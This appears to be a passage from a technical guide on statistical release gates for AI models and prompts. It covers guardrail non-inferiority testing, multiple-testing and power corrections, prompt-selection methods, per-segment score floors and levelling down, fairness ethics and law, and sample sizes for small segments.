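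Medical regulators have faced the same problem for much longer and haven't found a general formula either. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) requires trial sponsors to justify a margin on both clinical and statistical grounds, and acknowledges in its guideline that no rule can cover every clinical situation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines one of its margins as the largest clinically acceptable difference between the new drug and the established one. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, drug companies complained that this definition was unclear and subjective, but the FDA kept the wording.

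The medical guidance also fits guardrails imperfectly, because much of it concerns whether a new drug works about as well as an old one. A guardrail is more like a check on side effects, and the FDA guidance explicitly gives no recommendations for using these trials to evaluate safety. A draft EMA guideline does include comparisons of risk.

For teams that cannot yet justify a margin, Spotify recommends starting with inferiority tests and switching after tracking the guardrails through at least a dozen experiments. By then, the team should know how much each metric normally varies. Spotify's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* reports that almost all teams make the switch within a year.

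### Spotify's decision rule

Schultzberg and colleagues combine the separate tests into one rule. A team should ship the candidate if and only if:

1. at least one success metric is significantly better, and
2. every guardrail is significantly non-inferior.

A success metric is a measure that the change is meant to improve. A team with a single primary metric has one success metric, but the rule allows several. The rule was designed for A/B tests, but the argument for it depends only on each test having known error rates, so a team can also use it with scores from a fixed test set.

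Many experimenters make each test stricter when they run several, because every additional test is another chance of a false alarm. For guardrails under this rule, that would be a mistake. In a non-inferiority test, a significant result clears the candidate, so the error to worry about is a false pass. Suppose the candidate really does breach one margin. It can ship only if it passes that guardrail's test, which has a probability of at most α, usually 5%, and every other test as well. Each additional condition can only lower the overall probability:

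$$P(\text{all guardrails pass}) \le \min_j P(\text{guardrail } j \text{ passes}) \le \alpha$$

Each guardrail can therefore keep the full 5% threshold, however many there are. Success metrics need the usual correction, because a significant gain on any one of them is enough to count as success. With five unrelated success metrics and no real improvement, the chance that at least one shows a significant gain is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Dividing the threshold by the number of success metrics brings the overall chance back to 5% or less.

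Each added guardrail lowers the power of the combined decision, because a good candidate has to pass every guardrail and could fail any of them by chance. If ten guardrails are independent and each test has 80% power, a harmless candidate passes all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

To correct for this, let β be the acceptable chance of missing a good candidate, such as 20%, and let G be the number of guardrails. The candidate has to pass G guardrail tests and show a gain in success, which makes G + 1 conditions. The chance of failing at least one condition cannot exceed the sum of the chances of failing each. If the team designs every test to miss with probability at most

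$$\beta^* = \frac{\beta}{G + 1}$$

the sum is at most β, whether or not the metrics are related. With ten guardrails, β* is 0.20 / 11, or 1.8%, so each test needs about 98.2% power.

The price is a larger sample. Because the required number of observations is proportional to (z_α + z_β)², the increase follows from the earlier formula:

| Guardrails | Chance that all pass at 80% power each | Power needed in each test | Sample size, relative to 80% power |
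|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90.0% | 1.39 times |
| 5 | 33% | 96.7% | 1.96 times |
| 10 | 11% | 98.2% | 2.26 times |
| 20 | 1% | 99.0% | 2.57 times |

*Calculated for independent guardrails, one success metric, a one-sided 5% threshold and 80% power for the whole decision.*

The first few guardrails increase the required sample size the most. Going from none to five nearly doubles it, while going from ten to twenty adds only about 14%.

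Some of Spotify's pages explain the correction differently. *What is a Non-inferiority Test?* presents it as a way to avoid missing a real regression. In the mathematics of Schultzberg and colleagues, the 5% threshold guards against missed regressions, and the power correction protects good candidates from being rejected by mistake. A team that skips the correction will mostly lose improvements, and won't let more harmful changes through unless its members get used to overruling failed guardrails.

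### What the correction costs in practice

The increase in sample size applies only to the metric that needs the most data, because all the metrics share one sample. A team has to make that sample large enough for the noisiest metric or the tightest margin, which gives the other tests more power than they need. If ten guardrails include one very noisy measure of cost, making that measure less noisy may reduce the required sample more than dropping several of the others.

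The correction is also too cautious when metrics move together, as the time to the first word and the time to the last word often do. Schultzberg and colleagues simulated experiments with five success metrics, five guardrails and four further checks, in which the candidate was a real improvement and harmed nothing. With independent metrics, the uncorrected design approved the candidate 25.5% of the time and the corrected design 85.9%. With almost perfectly correlated metrics, the figures were 61.8% and 95.2%, so the corrected design used a larger sample than it needed for an 80% approval rate.

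They also tried a refinement, Nyholt's method, which replaces the number of tests M with an estimate of how many independent tests they amount to:

$$M_E = 1 + (M - 1)\left(1 - \frac{V_\lambda}{M}\right)$$

V_λ, the variance of the eigenvalues of the metrics' correlation matrix, measures how strongly the metrics are correlated. If they are unrelated, V_λ is zero and M_E equals M. V_λ rises to M when they are perfectly correlated, and they then count as a single test. Using M_E lowered the approval rate for the strongly correlated metrics from 95.2% to 86.9%, closer to the 80% the team requested. With five success metrics and five guardrails, the saving is small unless the correlation is strong, but it is substantial when there are many correlated metrics.

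Spotify's full rule also requires that no metric show a statistically significant deterioration and that no check find a fault in the experiment itself. One such check compares the number of users in each group with the number expected from random assignment. A significant result on any of these tests blocks the candidate, so here adding tests does increase the chance of a false alarm. Spotify therefore divides the significance threshold for these tests by the number of them.

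If α₋ is the total false-alarm rate allowed for these checks, the power correction becomes

$$\beta^* = \frac{\beta - \alpha_-}{(1 - \alpha_-)(G + 1)}$$

With ten guardrails, an α₋ of 1% lowers β* only from 1.82% to 1.74%, which hardly affects the sample size. But α₋ must stay below β, because if the extra checks could wrongly block 20% of good candidates, no amount of data would guarantee that the rule approves 80% of them.

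A team can reduce the sample size it needs by giving margins only to the guardrails that matter most. Spotify's *Lesson 3* explains that a guardrail without a margin doesn't increase the sample needed for the decision to ship, because it doesn't have to pass a non-inferiority test. Such a guardrail still counts toward the correction for false alarms, so adding many of them makes each check less sensitive.

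Schultzberg and colleagues observe that experimenters often leave metrics out of the guardrails because the required sample is too large, then consider them anyway when deciding whether to ship. Leaving a metric out in this way doesn't reduce risk, because it still influences the decision and nobody has calculated how often it will lead to the wrong choice. The problem grows quickly when a team tests many segments as well as many metrics.

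### Choosing prompts within a limit

A prompt optimiser that produces a hundred candidates cannot afford thousands of trials for each. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits*, study how to spend a fixed budget of trials to find the *best feasible prompt*, which is the one with the highest primary score among those that meet a limit. Their method, GENSEC, works in rounds:

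1. It runs the remaining prompts on randomly chosen examples and records both the primary metric and the limited one.
2. It estimates each prompt's average on both metrics.
3. It ranks the prompts. Those that appear to meet the limit come first, ordered by primary score, and the rest follow, ordered by how close they are to meeting it.
4. It drops the lowest-ranked prompts and spends the next round's trials on the others, until one is left.

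In the early rounds, when the estimate may be wrong, the ranking keeps a prompt that narrowly misses the limit if there is room for it. It is also meant to remove prompts that score better on the primary metric than the best prompt within the limit, but only because they break the limit. An optimiser that used only the primary score would choose those prompts.

Li and colleagues also derive how hard the search is. With two metrics, a limit τ on the second, and x* as the best feasible prompt, the difficulty of ruling out a rival x depends on the gap

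$$\Delta(x) = \min\Big\{\max\big(\tau - m_2(x),\ m_1(x^*) - m_1(x)\big),\ \ m_2(x^*) - \tau\Big\}$$

A rival is easy to eliminate if it misses the limit by a lot or has a much lower primary score. The last term is the distance between the best prompt and the limit. If the best prompt barely meets the limit, the search can easily discard it by mistake, even when every rival is poor. In their bound for one version of the method, the number of trials needed grows with one over the square of the smallest gap, so halving that gap requires about four times as many.

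They tested the method on prompts for summarising news articles, using two datasets and two small models. The primary metric was overlap with a reference summary, and the limit was on brevity. In the two settings where the advantage was largest, their methods recovered more than 80% and 90% of the score of the best prompt that met the limit, compared with 20–50% for a baseline that tested every prompt equally often. On one dataset, with 100 prompts and an average of three trials each, the simpler version of GENSEC scored 0.134 and the baseline scored 0.021.

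Those scores are somewhat lenient, because a prompt counted as zero only if it missed the brevity limit by more than 10%. GENSEC also compares the limit with the estimated average, without a confidence interval, so a prompt whose true brevity is exactly at the limit appears to meet it about half the time. This is acceptable for narrowing down a hundred prompts, but the winner should still pass a non-inferiority test on new examples before it replaces the incumbent.

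### Choosing prompts from a front

MO-CAPO returns a Pareto front of prompts for accuracy and cost, which leaves the trade-off between them open. It creates new prompts by having a language model combine and rewrite existing ones, and by varying the worked examples they contain. It tests each new prompt on small blocks of data, compares it with the nearest prompt on the current front, and stops testing it if the existing one is better on both accuracy and cost. On average, it needed about 90 test examples per prompt instead of the full 300, and in some settings it examined several times as many prompts for the same budget.

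Büssing and colleagues compared it with a standard method for building fronts, NSGA-II, on four tasks and three models. To imitate how people would use the result, they chose prompts from each front using one set of data, under many different preferences between accuracy and cost, then scored those prompts on another set. MO-CAPO did better in 8 of the 12 combinations, although each result rests on only three runs. Searching for cheap prompts didn't noticeably reduce the best accuracy available. The most accurate prompts it found were not significantly different in accuracy from those of CAPO and GEPA, which each aim for one best prompt. With only 12 combinations to compare, that is weak evidence that they are equally good. (GEPA also uses the word "Pareto", but for the way it keeps its search varied, not for a trade-off between metrics.)

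In an experiment with the cost formula, an optimiser controlled some costs much better than others. When Büssing and colleagues set the price of input tokens to zero, prompts became more than twice as long for grade-school mathematics and more than three times as long for text classification. When they set the price of output tokens to zero, the length of the answers changed by only about 1% in mathematics and rose by roughly 40% in classification, where results varied widely between runs. The optimiser writes the prompt but influences the answer only indirectly. A team worried about long answers may therefore need a separate guardrail on output tokens, since a cheaper prompt can keep the combined cost within its limit while the answers get longer.

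## Setting a minimum score for each segment

Guardrails on cost or delay would not stop a team from releasing the support assistant's candidate A, which does better on common requests but much worse on Spanish ones. To prevent that, the team has to set a minimum success rate for each segment. It can define this minimum in several ways, and a candidate that meets one definition may fail another.

### Four rules

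Let s_g(x) be the score of candidate x in segment g, and let x₀ be the incumbent. An *absolute floor* sets a minimum τ for each segment:

$$s_g(x) \ge \tau_g \quad \text{for every } g$$

A *loss limit* compares each segment with the incumbent. The drop may not exceed ν, which is a non-inferiority margin for that segment:

$$s_g(x) \ge s_g(x_0) - \nu_g \quad \text{for every } g$$

A *gap limit* restricts the distance between the best and worst segments to κ:

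$$\max_g s_g(x) - \min_g s_g(x) \le \kappa$$

A team can also drop the limits and simply choose the candidate with the highest worst-segment score:

$$\arg\max_x\ \min_g\ s_g(x)$$

Suppose the support team sets a floor of 80%, a loss limit of 3 points and a gap limit of 8 points. It also has a new candidate, C, which solves 80% of conversations in every segment.

| | Incumbent | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
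|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account questions (70%) | 88 | 92 | 90 | 80 |
| Technical faults (20%) | 80 | 83 | 82 | 80 |
| Refund disputes (6%) | 82 | 80 | 82 | 80 |
| Spanish-language requests (4%) | 84 | 64 | 83 | 80 |
| Average over all traffic | 85.9 | 88.4 | 87.6 | 80.0 |
| Worst-segment score (floor 80) | 80, pass | 64, **fail** | 82, pass | 80, pass |
| Largest loss in a segment (limit 3) | – | 20, **fail** | 1, pass | 8, **fail** |
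| Gap between segments (limit 8) | 8, pass | 28, **fail** | 8, pass | 0, pass |

*Invented example.*

Candidate A fails all three limits because of its Spanish score. Candidate B passes all three and also has the highest worst-segment score.

But B only just meets the gap limit. If the developers raised its score on account questions from 90 to 91 and changed nothing else, the gap would grow to 9 points and B would fail. No customer would be worse off, and the segment with most of the traffic would be better off. The change would not make B fail any of the other rules.

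### Candidate C and levelling down

Candidate C passes the floor and has no gap between segments. But compared with the incumbent, no segment does better, three do worse, and the assistant solves 588 fewer conversations in every 10,000. Narrowing a gap by making the better-off segment do worse is called *levelling down*.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down is widespread in methods meant to make models treat demographic groups alike. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and has lower *recall* for Black patients than for white ones, so it flags a smaller share of the Black patients who will develop the disease. The developers can raise recall for Black patients by changing their least certain "low risk" predictions to "high risk". This catches more cancers but causes more false alarms, so it is worthwhile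 only up to a point. If a gap remains at that point, the only way left to close it is to change some white patients' predictions from high risk to low. The system then misses more cancers among white patients without helping any Black patients.

Many methods do this because they look for the most accurate model among those with equal recall. Suppose recall is 90% in one group and 70% in the other. To bring both to 80%, a method has to change some predictions in each group, and it can pick the ones with the lowest confidence scores. Raising the lower group to 90% means also changing predictions with fairly high confidence scores, which reduces accuracy more. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Corbett-Davies and colleagues that moving both groups towards each other is optimal when the model's confidence scores are reliable.

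Mittelstadt and colleagues also ran introductory examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM AI Fairness 360. With Fairlearn, they enforced three different fairness measures on census data, after allowing larger decision trees so the models could tell the groups apart. Each time, the gap narrowed partly because the better-off group did worse. IBM's toolkit had the same effect on credit data. These are small demonstrations, but the researchers also cite an image-recognition study by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most methods lowered average recall for every group. Developers easily overlook such losses because fairness reports usually give only the difference between groups, not each group's score.

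A gap is therefore more useful as a warning than as a condition for release. Mittelstadt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and instead propose "minimum rate constraints", which are floors on rates such as recall. These floors still need a guardrail, because a cancer model that flags everybody has perfect recall in every group.

Maximising the worst-segment score avoids levelling down, and *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) explains why in terms of error rates. If a model has the same error rate in every group, that rate is also its highest. A model whose highest group error rate is as low as possible can't exceed that rate in any group, so every group does at least as well as it would under equal error rates. In the support example, C scores 80 in every segment, and B, which has the best worst-segment score, scores above 80 in all of them.

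The incumbent and C tie under this rule, each with a worst-segment score of 80, although C is plainly worse. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) extends the rule to break such ties by comparing the second-worst group, then the third-worst, and so on. The incumbent's second-lowest score is 82 and C's is 80, so the incumbent wins.

Levelling down is occasionally defensible. Mittelstadt and colleagues mention US college athletics, where men's teams have long had so much money that most colleges couldn't afford to fund women's teams at the same level. A fair baseline may then require cuts to the men's funding. Correct answers aren't scarce in the way money is, because a worse answer in English doesn't produce a better one in Spanish. The exception could apply to the support assistant if customers in both languages were waiting for the same few human agents.

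### Combining the rules

An absolute floor alone lets a strong segment sink to the minimum, as account questions do under candidate C. A loss limit alone lets a bad segment stay bad, because a segment that scores 55 today may go on scoring 55, or even 52. Together they give each segment the stricter of the two minimums:

$$s_g(x) \ge \max\big(\tau_g,\ s_g(x_0) - \nu_g\big)$$

For the support assistant, this gives minimum scores of 85 for account questions, 80 for technical faults and for refund disputes, and 81 for Spanish requests. C fails on account questions and Spanish requests. B passes in every segment by at least two points. The team can still choose the candidate with the highest average among those that pass.

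All of this treats the scores as exact, which they seldom are in a segment as small as Spanish.

### Choosing the number

A floor of 80 is a round number, and a team should be able to say why it isn't 75 or 90. It can work the number out from the harm that failures cause. Let v be the benefit of a solved conversation and h the cost of a failed one, both compared with sending the customer straight to a member of staff. The assistant does more good than harm in a segment if

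$$v\,s \ge h\,(1 - s) \quad\Rightarrow\quad s \ge \frac{h}{v + h}$$

If a solved conversation saves $4 of staff time and a failed one costs $16 in follow-up work and lost business, the floor is 16 / 20, or 80%. If a failed refund dispute costs $36, the floor for that segment is 90%, and the incumbent is already 8 points below it. Floors should differ between segments because the harm from a failure does. The cost of a failure should also include what the customer loses. Wrong advice about a medicine or a visa may harm the customer far more than the company.

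Basing the floor on the current version's score is easier, because the team already has the data and knows that at least that version will pass. Customers also keep roughly the quality they have come to rely on. But a segment that the current version serves poorly can stay that way, and if each release sets the baseline for the next, small permitted losses can add up.

A human standard avoids both problems but takes more work. The company asks trained staff to answer a sample of requests from each segment, and graders score their answers alongside the assistant's without knowing which is which. If Spanish-speaking staff solve 86% of their sample, the team can justify a floor of about 86%. It might accept somewhat less because the assistant answers immediately and is available at night. The sample also shows which segments are hard for anyone. If staff solve only 75% of technical faults because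 some need an engineer's visit, a floor of 80% may be unachievable for any version of the assistant. A human standard is less useful where staff also serve a group badly, since their poor results would set the floor.

The team should set each segment's floor, like a guardrail's margin, before it sees any candidate's results. Otherwise, it will be tempted to set the floor just below the score of the candidate it already likes.

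### When no candidate passes

If the developers had never found candidate B, a strict gate would keep the incumbent for everybody, because A and C both fail. This would protect Spanish-speaking customers, but customers with account questions and technical faults would miss out on the 340 extra conversations per 10,000 that A would have solved for them.

The team could lower the floor, which is reasonable when a candidate narrowly misses it or when the floor turns out to be higher than even staff achieve. The team should record the new floor, the reason for the change, who approved it and the date on which the old floor returns. A written record also makes the size of the concession obvious. Letting candidate A through would mean lowering the minimum for Spanish from 81 to 64, which few managers would want to approve.

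More data is the better remedy for a neglected segment, as it was for the English learners in Wang and colleagues' study and for Lithuanian in Rasymas and Kvedaras's. The developers might also find a version like B by collecting more data. They should read the failed test conversations first, because some of the failures may be marking errors.

If neither works in time, the team can release A and keep the incumbent for Spanish requests only. Spanish then stays at 84, and the average over all traffic comes to 89.2, which is better than B's 87.6. Refund disputes lose 2 points, within the limit. (The gap between segments would be 12 points, so a strict gap limit would forbid this arrangement, though it gives no segment a large loss.)

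However, running two versions requires a program to sort the requests, and it will make mistakes. If it sends a share m of Spanish requests to candidate A, the Spanish score becomes 84 − 20m, which falls to the minimum of 81 when m is 15%. A program can identify Spanish far more reliably than that, but it may misroute a refund dispute that starts out looking like an account question.

The second version also needs its own tests, security fixes and monitoring, which we'll suppose cost $3,000 a month. If a company has 100,000 conversations a month, 4,000 of them in Spanish, the incumbent solves 800 more of the Spanish ones than A would, at a cost of $3.75 for each additional one solved. If a smaller company has 10,000 conversations a month, 400 of them in Spanish, the incumbent solves only 80 more, at $37.50 each. Staff could handle all 400 for $1,600, or $4 each, so the smaller company should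 withdraw the assistant from Spanish conversations. Either arrangement should have an end date, because customers left on the old version get none of the later improvements, and the vendor may retire the model it runs on.

Sometimes the incumbent is already below the floor. If the team sets the Spanish floor at the human standard of 86, the incumbent fails at 84 and B fails at 83. A strict gate would then reject B and keep the incumbent, which also fails and leaves 176 more customers in every 10,000 without a solution than B would. For a segment already below its floor, it makes more sense to apply the loss limit to each new candidate and set a deadline for reaching the floor.

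### The ethical dispute

Even when everything works as intended, in every 10,000 conversations B solves 160 fewer account questions and technical faults than A, and 88 more refund disputes and Spanish requests. Choosing B therefore means 72 fewer solutions overall. Philosophers disagree about whether a trade like that can be right.

Utilitarians hold that the best choice is the one with the greatest total benefit. If every solved conversation does the same amount of good, they should choose A. They should choose B if a solution in Spanish does more than about twice as much good as any other, which could be the case if Spanish-speaking customers have fewer other ways to get help. The floor then corrects for a difference in benefit that the success rate leaves out. The strongest objection to utilitarianism is that a total ignores who gets the benefit, so enough small gains for many people can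 justify any loss to a few. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that this treats separate people as if they were one person, who can accept a loss today for a gain tomorrow.

Rawls proposed that people choosing the rules of their society without knowing their own place in it would allow inequalities only if these benefited the least advantaged. This is often summed up as *maximin*, or making the minimum as large as possible, and choosing the best worst-segment score has the same form. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that maximin lets a trivial gain for the worst off outweigh enormous losses for everyone else. For example, a candidate support assistant that scored 81 in every segment would beat the incumbent under maximin, because the lowest score would rise from 80 to 81. In every 10,000 conversations, it would solve 20 more technical faults but 508 fewer cases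 in the other segments combined. Rawls could answer that he meant his principle for a society's main institutions and people's prospects over a whole life, not for single decisions like this one. Derek Parfit's milder *priority view* gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is, but lets a large enough benefit to others outweigh it.

Harry Frankfurt argued in "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987) that it doesn't matter morally whether people have equal amounts, as long as each has enough. An absolute floor applies the same idea to segments. But a lot then depends on a single cutoff. With a floor of 80, a fall from 80 to 79 would be a concern, but a fall from 99 to 81 would not. And if the aim is for as many people as possible to have enough, it may be best to help those just below the cutoff and abandon those far below it.

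Maximising the average subject to floors combines utilitarianism with Frankfurt's idea that everyone should have enough. The case for it is strongest when a failure seriously harms customers and they have no other way to get help. A Spanish-speaking customer who gets a bad answer but can reach a person within five minutes arguably still has enough. This favours basing floors on the harm a failure would cause rather than on a general belief that all scores should be alike.

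### Pass rates in American schools

The worry about people far below the line has been tested in education. The No Child Left Behind Act, which took effect in the United States in 2002, judged schools by the share of pupils who reached a "proficient" score in reading and mathematics. Each school had to meet a target for its pupils as a whole and for subgroups, such as pupils from poor families, pupils from each major ethnic group and pupils still learning English, so strong results in one subgroup could not make up for weak results in another.

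Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, studied its effects in Chicago, where the school district had introduced a similar system in 1996. For each reform, they compared pupils who took the tests before the results counted with those who took them afterwards, separating children with weak, middling and strong earlier scores. After both reforms, scores rose noticeably for the middle group but not for the weakest. In an earlier version, Neal and Schanzenbach (2007) reported only mixed evidence of gains among the strongest.

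Suppose three pupils score 25, 55 and 90 on a test with a pass mark of 60, and extra lessons would add 8 points to any one pupil's score. Only the pupil at 55 would move from failing to passing, so a school that wants a better pass rate gives the lessons to that pupil.

The required standard differed between grades and years, and Neal and Schanzenbach conclude from the differences in results that teachers shift attention towards pupils near the current standard. They inferred this from test scores, not from records of how teachers spent their time. Studies of such systems also disagree about which pupils gain, with findings that vary by place and test, so Chicago's pattern may not hold everywhere.

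Replacing a count of passes with a graded target could reduce the problem, but the weakest pupil might still not come first. Suppose a school gets credit for every point a pupil gains up to the pass mark. It would then earn 8 points of credit for giving the lessons to the pupil at 25, 5 for the pupil at 55 and none for the pupil at 90, so it would have a reason to start with the weakest. But if the weakest pupil would gain only 3 points from the same lessons, the pupil at 55 would still come first.

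A floor on a segment's average score doesn't create this problem among the requests inside the segment, because each solved request raises the average equally. It can come back when a team counts segments. Suppose an assistant works in 30 languages and its developers report how many of them score at least 80. The quickest way to improve that count is to work on a language at 78 and ignore one at 50. The total shortfall is a better measure of progress:

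$$\text{shortfall} = \sum_g \max\big(0,\ \tau_g - s_g\big)$$

If the floor is 80, raising one language's score from 78 to 80 reduces the total shortfall by 2 points. Raising another's from 50 to 60 reduces it by 10, though that language still fails. A gate that requires every language to pass keeps the team from forgetting the hardest one, unless they exempt it.

### The four-fifths rule in hiring

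American employment law has a well-known threshold that limits a gap and sets no minimum. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the *four-fifths rule*, the agencies generally treat a hiring test as having an adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group:

$$\frac{\min_g r_g}{\max_g r_g} < 0.8$$

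where r is the share of a group's applicants whom the employer selects. If an employer takes 60% of male applicants and 45% of female ones, the ratio is 0.75. It can satisfy the rule by taking 48% of the women, or by levelling down and taking only 56% of the men. Since jobs are limited, hiring more women may in practice mean hiring fewer men.

A ratio would suit most AI metrics badly, because the result depends on whether a team counts successes or failures. If an assistant succeeds on 98% of English requests and 88% of Spanish ones, the ratio of success rates is 0.90, which is above four-fifths. But the assistant fails six times as often in Spanish, on 12% of requests compared with 2%.

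Falling below the four-fifths threshold doesn't settle a case. *EEOC To Close Investigations Of Disparate Impact Discrimination* (Paretti, 2025) outlines the legal procedure, which grew out of the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*. Duke Power required a high school diploma or a pass in aptitude tests for its best-paid departments, and white employees were almost ten times as likely as Black employees to qualify. Under the law Congress codified in 1991, the person complaining must first show that a practice affects one group disproportionately. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business, but still loses if it refused an equally effective alternative without the same effect.

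A release process could use the same sequence when a candidate creates a large gap between segments. The developers would have to justify the gap, then show that they had looked for a version that performs as well without it, which would help distinguish a real trade-off from neglect.

The rule's future is uncertain. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces these laws, told its offices to close complaints based only on disproportionate effects. An employment lawyer quoted in The Independent's *Civil rights agency drops a key tool used to investigate workplace discrimination* said that discrimination by AI systems is more likely to be of this kind than intentional. On 16 October 2026 the EEOC submitted for White House review a final rule withdrawing the interpretive parts of its guidelines. According to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends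 OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), these parts probably include the guidance on identifying adverse impact. Applicants could still sue, because employers' liability comes from the Civil Rights Act, not the guidelines.

### What the EU AI Act asks developers to document

The European Union's AI Act deals with differences between groups through disclosure. Its fourth annex, reproduced on the European Commission's *Annex 4* page, lists the technical documentation that must accompany a high-risk AI system. Point 3 covers the system's capabilities and limits, including its expected overall accuracy and its accuracy for the specific people or groups on whom the developer intends it to be used.

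This point does not set a floor. A developer could report 95% accuracy overall and 60% for one group, and the documentation would still be complete in that respect. But readers would see both numbers, and a hospital or employer choosing between systems could apply its own floor.

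## Choosing segments and measuring the small ones

A developer who has to report accuracy for each group must first choose which groups to measure. Anyone who sets floors must make the same choice, and then needs enough test cases from each group to get a usable score.

### Listing segments in advance

A team can choose most of its segments before it sees any results. Some matter because failures in them do serious harm, such as questions about medicines. The law requires others. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, requires a published audit with results by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. According to Tomar's *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), the audit must also state how many people's category is unknown. But the city's rules let auditors leave out any category with less than 2% of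 the data, so the smallest groups can be missing from a lawful audit.

Developers can use their knowledge of the product to add segments such as languages, subscription plans and very long sessions. They can also add segments based on past faults. A list limited to topics and types of user would have missed Anthropic's misrouted requests and the Claude Code sessions that had sat idle.

### Searching for segments with high error

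Researchers have built methods to search for weak segments that nobody would think to list. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the target as a subset whose average error exceeds the overall average by a set margin, and whose members are similar enough for a person to see what they have in common. The search needs data from outside the training set, because a model makes few mistakes on examples it has trained on.

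A common approach, which *VISLIX* (2025) outlines for image models, is to group similar inputs and look for groups with many errors. Applied to the support assistant, it could work like this:

1. Run the assistant on 2,000 conversations and mark each one solved or unsolved.
2. Use a language model to convert each conversation into a list of numbers, so that similar conversations get similar numbers.
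3. Sort the conversations into 50 clusters of about 40, according to how close their numbers are.
4. Calculate the failure rate in each cluster.
5. Read the conversations in the worst clusters and describe what they share, such as a double charge after a change of plan.
6. Collect new conversations that fit the description and measure the failure rate again.

The last step matters because the search will turn up a cluster that looks bad even if none is. Suppose the true failure rate is 14% in every cluster. With 40 conversations in each, the worst of the 50 clusters will average about 11 failures, or 27%. People who read those conversations will probably find a common theme, because the clustering put similar ones together. If the developers then rewrite the prompt to fix the supposed problem, the cluster's failure rate on new conversations will drop back to about 14% even if the new prompt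 is no better, so the fix will seem to have worked.

The number of clusters is also hard to choose. *CB-SLICE* (2026) notes that it strongly affects the quality of the results and that researchers often pick it by rule of thumb. Too few clusters can mix a weak segment with ones that perform well, while too many leave each cluster with very little data.

*GH-ESD* (2025), a method for image tasks, starts from written hypotheses about what goes wrong. It scores how strongly each case matches a hypothesis, then checks whether errors become steadily more common as the match gets stronger. The result therefore depends less on the exact boundaries between clusters. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), which looks for weak spots in detecting toxic text, involves a person earlier by having a human labeller confirm whether particular cases belong to the suspected segment.

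### Crossed attributes

A system can do well enough for Spanish speakers and well enough on refunds, yet badly on refunds in Spanish. Checking combinations would reveal this, but each added attribute multiplies the number of segments and shrinks them. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, give an example with three yes-or-no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities:

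$$2^3 \times 3 \times 9 \times 12 = 2{,}592 \text{ groups}$$

A test set of 10,000 people would have fewer than four people per group on average. The support assistant's groups become too small to measure much sooner, when requests are split by just language and topic. If 6% of Spanish requests are about refunds, Spanish refund requests make up 0.24% of traffic, and a random sample of 1,000 conversations will contain two or three.

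Auditors often deal with this by dropping small groups. Tomar tested models on data from a large US census survey, using 18 groups formed by crossing nine racial categories with two sexes. After Tomar excluded groups with fewer than 25 people in the test data, an average of 12.2 groups remained. A worst-group score covers only the remaining groups, and a model might do worse on one of the excluded ones.

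Software can search a very large set of combinations without testing every one. In *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024) look for groups, within chosen size limits, in which one input feature influences the model unusually strongly or weakly. In COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, the number of prior offences mattered much more to predictions of reoffending in one group, which was largely Native American and African American men and made up about 9% of the training data. The model was only about 1% less accurate for this group, but training a separate model for the group raised accuracy by 7%.

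This method looks for unequal influence, so the groups it finds don't necessarily have high error. In about half of Chang and colleagues' comparisons, groups defined by several attributes showed a larger disparity on new data than groups defined by one. Combining attributes didn't reveal a larger disparity in the other comparisons, which suggests that a team should start with the combinations it has reason to worry about.

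### How many cases a small segment needs

Suppose the support team tests the assistant on 1,000 conversations drawn at random. About 40 will be in Spanish. If the assistant solves 84% of those, the standard error is √(0.84 × 0.16 / 40), or 5.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 73% to 95%.

The number of cases needed to show that a segment is above its floor is

$$n = \frac{\left(z_\alpha\sqrt{\tau(1-\tau)} + z_\beta\sqrt{s(1-s)}\right)^2}{(s-\tau)^2}$$

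where s is the segment's true score, τ is the floor, and the z terms are the same as for guardrails (1.64 and 0.84). For a true score of 84% and a floor of 80%, n is about 580. A random sample has to contain about 14,600 conversations to include that many in Spanish.

| True Spanish score | Spanish cases needed | Random sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 2,410 | 60,000 |
| 84% | 580 | 14,600 |
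| 86% | 250 | 6,300 |
| 88% | 135 | 3,400 |
| 90% | 83 | 2,100 |

*Cases needed for an 80% chance of showing that the score is above a floor of 80%, if Spanish is 4% of traffic.*

Catching a collapse takes far less data. Candidate A's true Spanish score is 64%, and about 45 Spanish conversations give an 80% chance of showing that this is below the floor. So the original 1,000 conversations are almost enough to catch candidate A, but far too few to confirm that a version scoring 84% meets the floor.

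Checking a loss limit also takes a lot of data, but the team can reduce the amount by testing both versions on the same conversations. If the incumbent and the candidate are equally good in Spanish and disagree on 10% of cases, showing that the loss is under 3 points takes about 690 conversations. With separate conversations for each version, it would take about 1,850 per version.

### Oversampling and reweighting

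The test set can be smaller if it *oversamples* small segments, which means giving them a larger share of the test set than they have in traffic. With 600 conversations from each of its four segments, the support team needs 2,400 in total instead of 14,600 or more.

The overall score then has to weight each segment by its share of traffic. A plain average over these 2,400 conversations would put the incumbent at 83.5%, because Spanish would count as much as account questions. The weighted average gives the correct 85.9%. This design makes the overall score somewhat less precise, because the largest segment supplies only a quarter of the cases. The score's 95% interval is about ±1.9 points, compared with ±1.4 for 2,400 conversations sampled in proportion to traffic.

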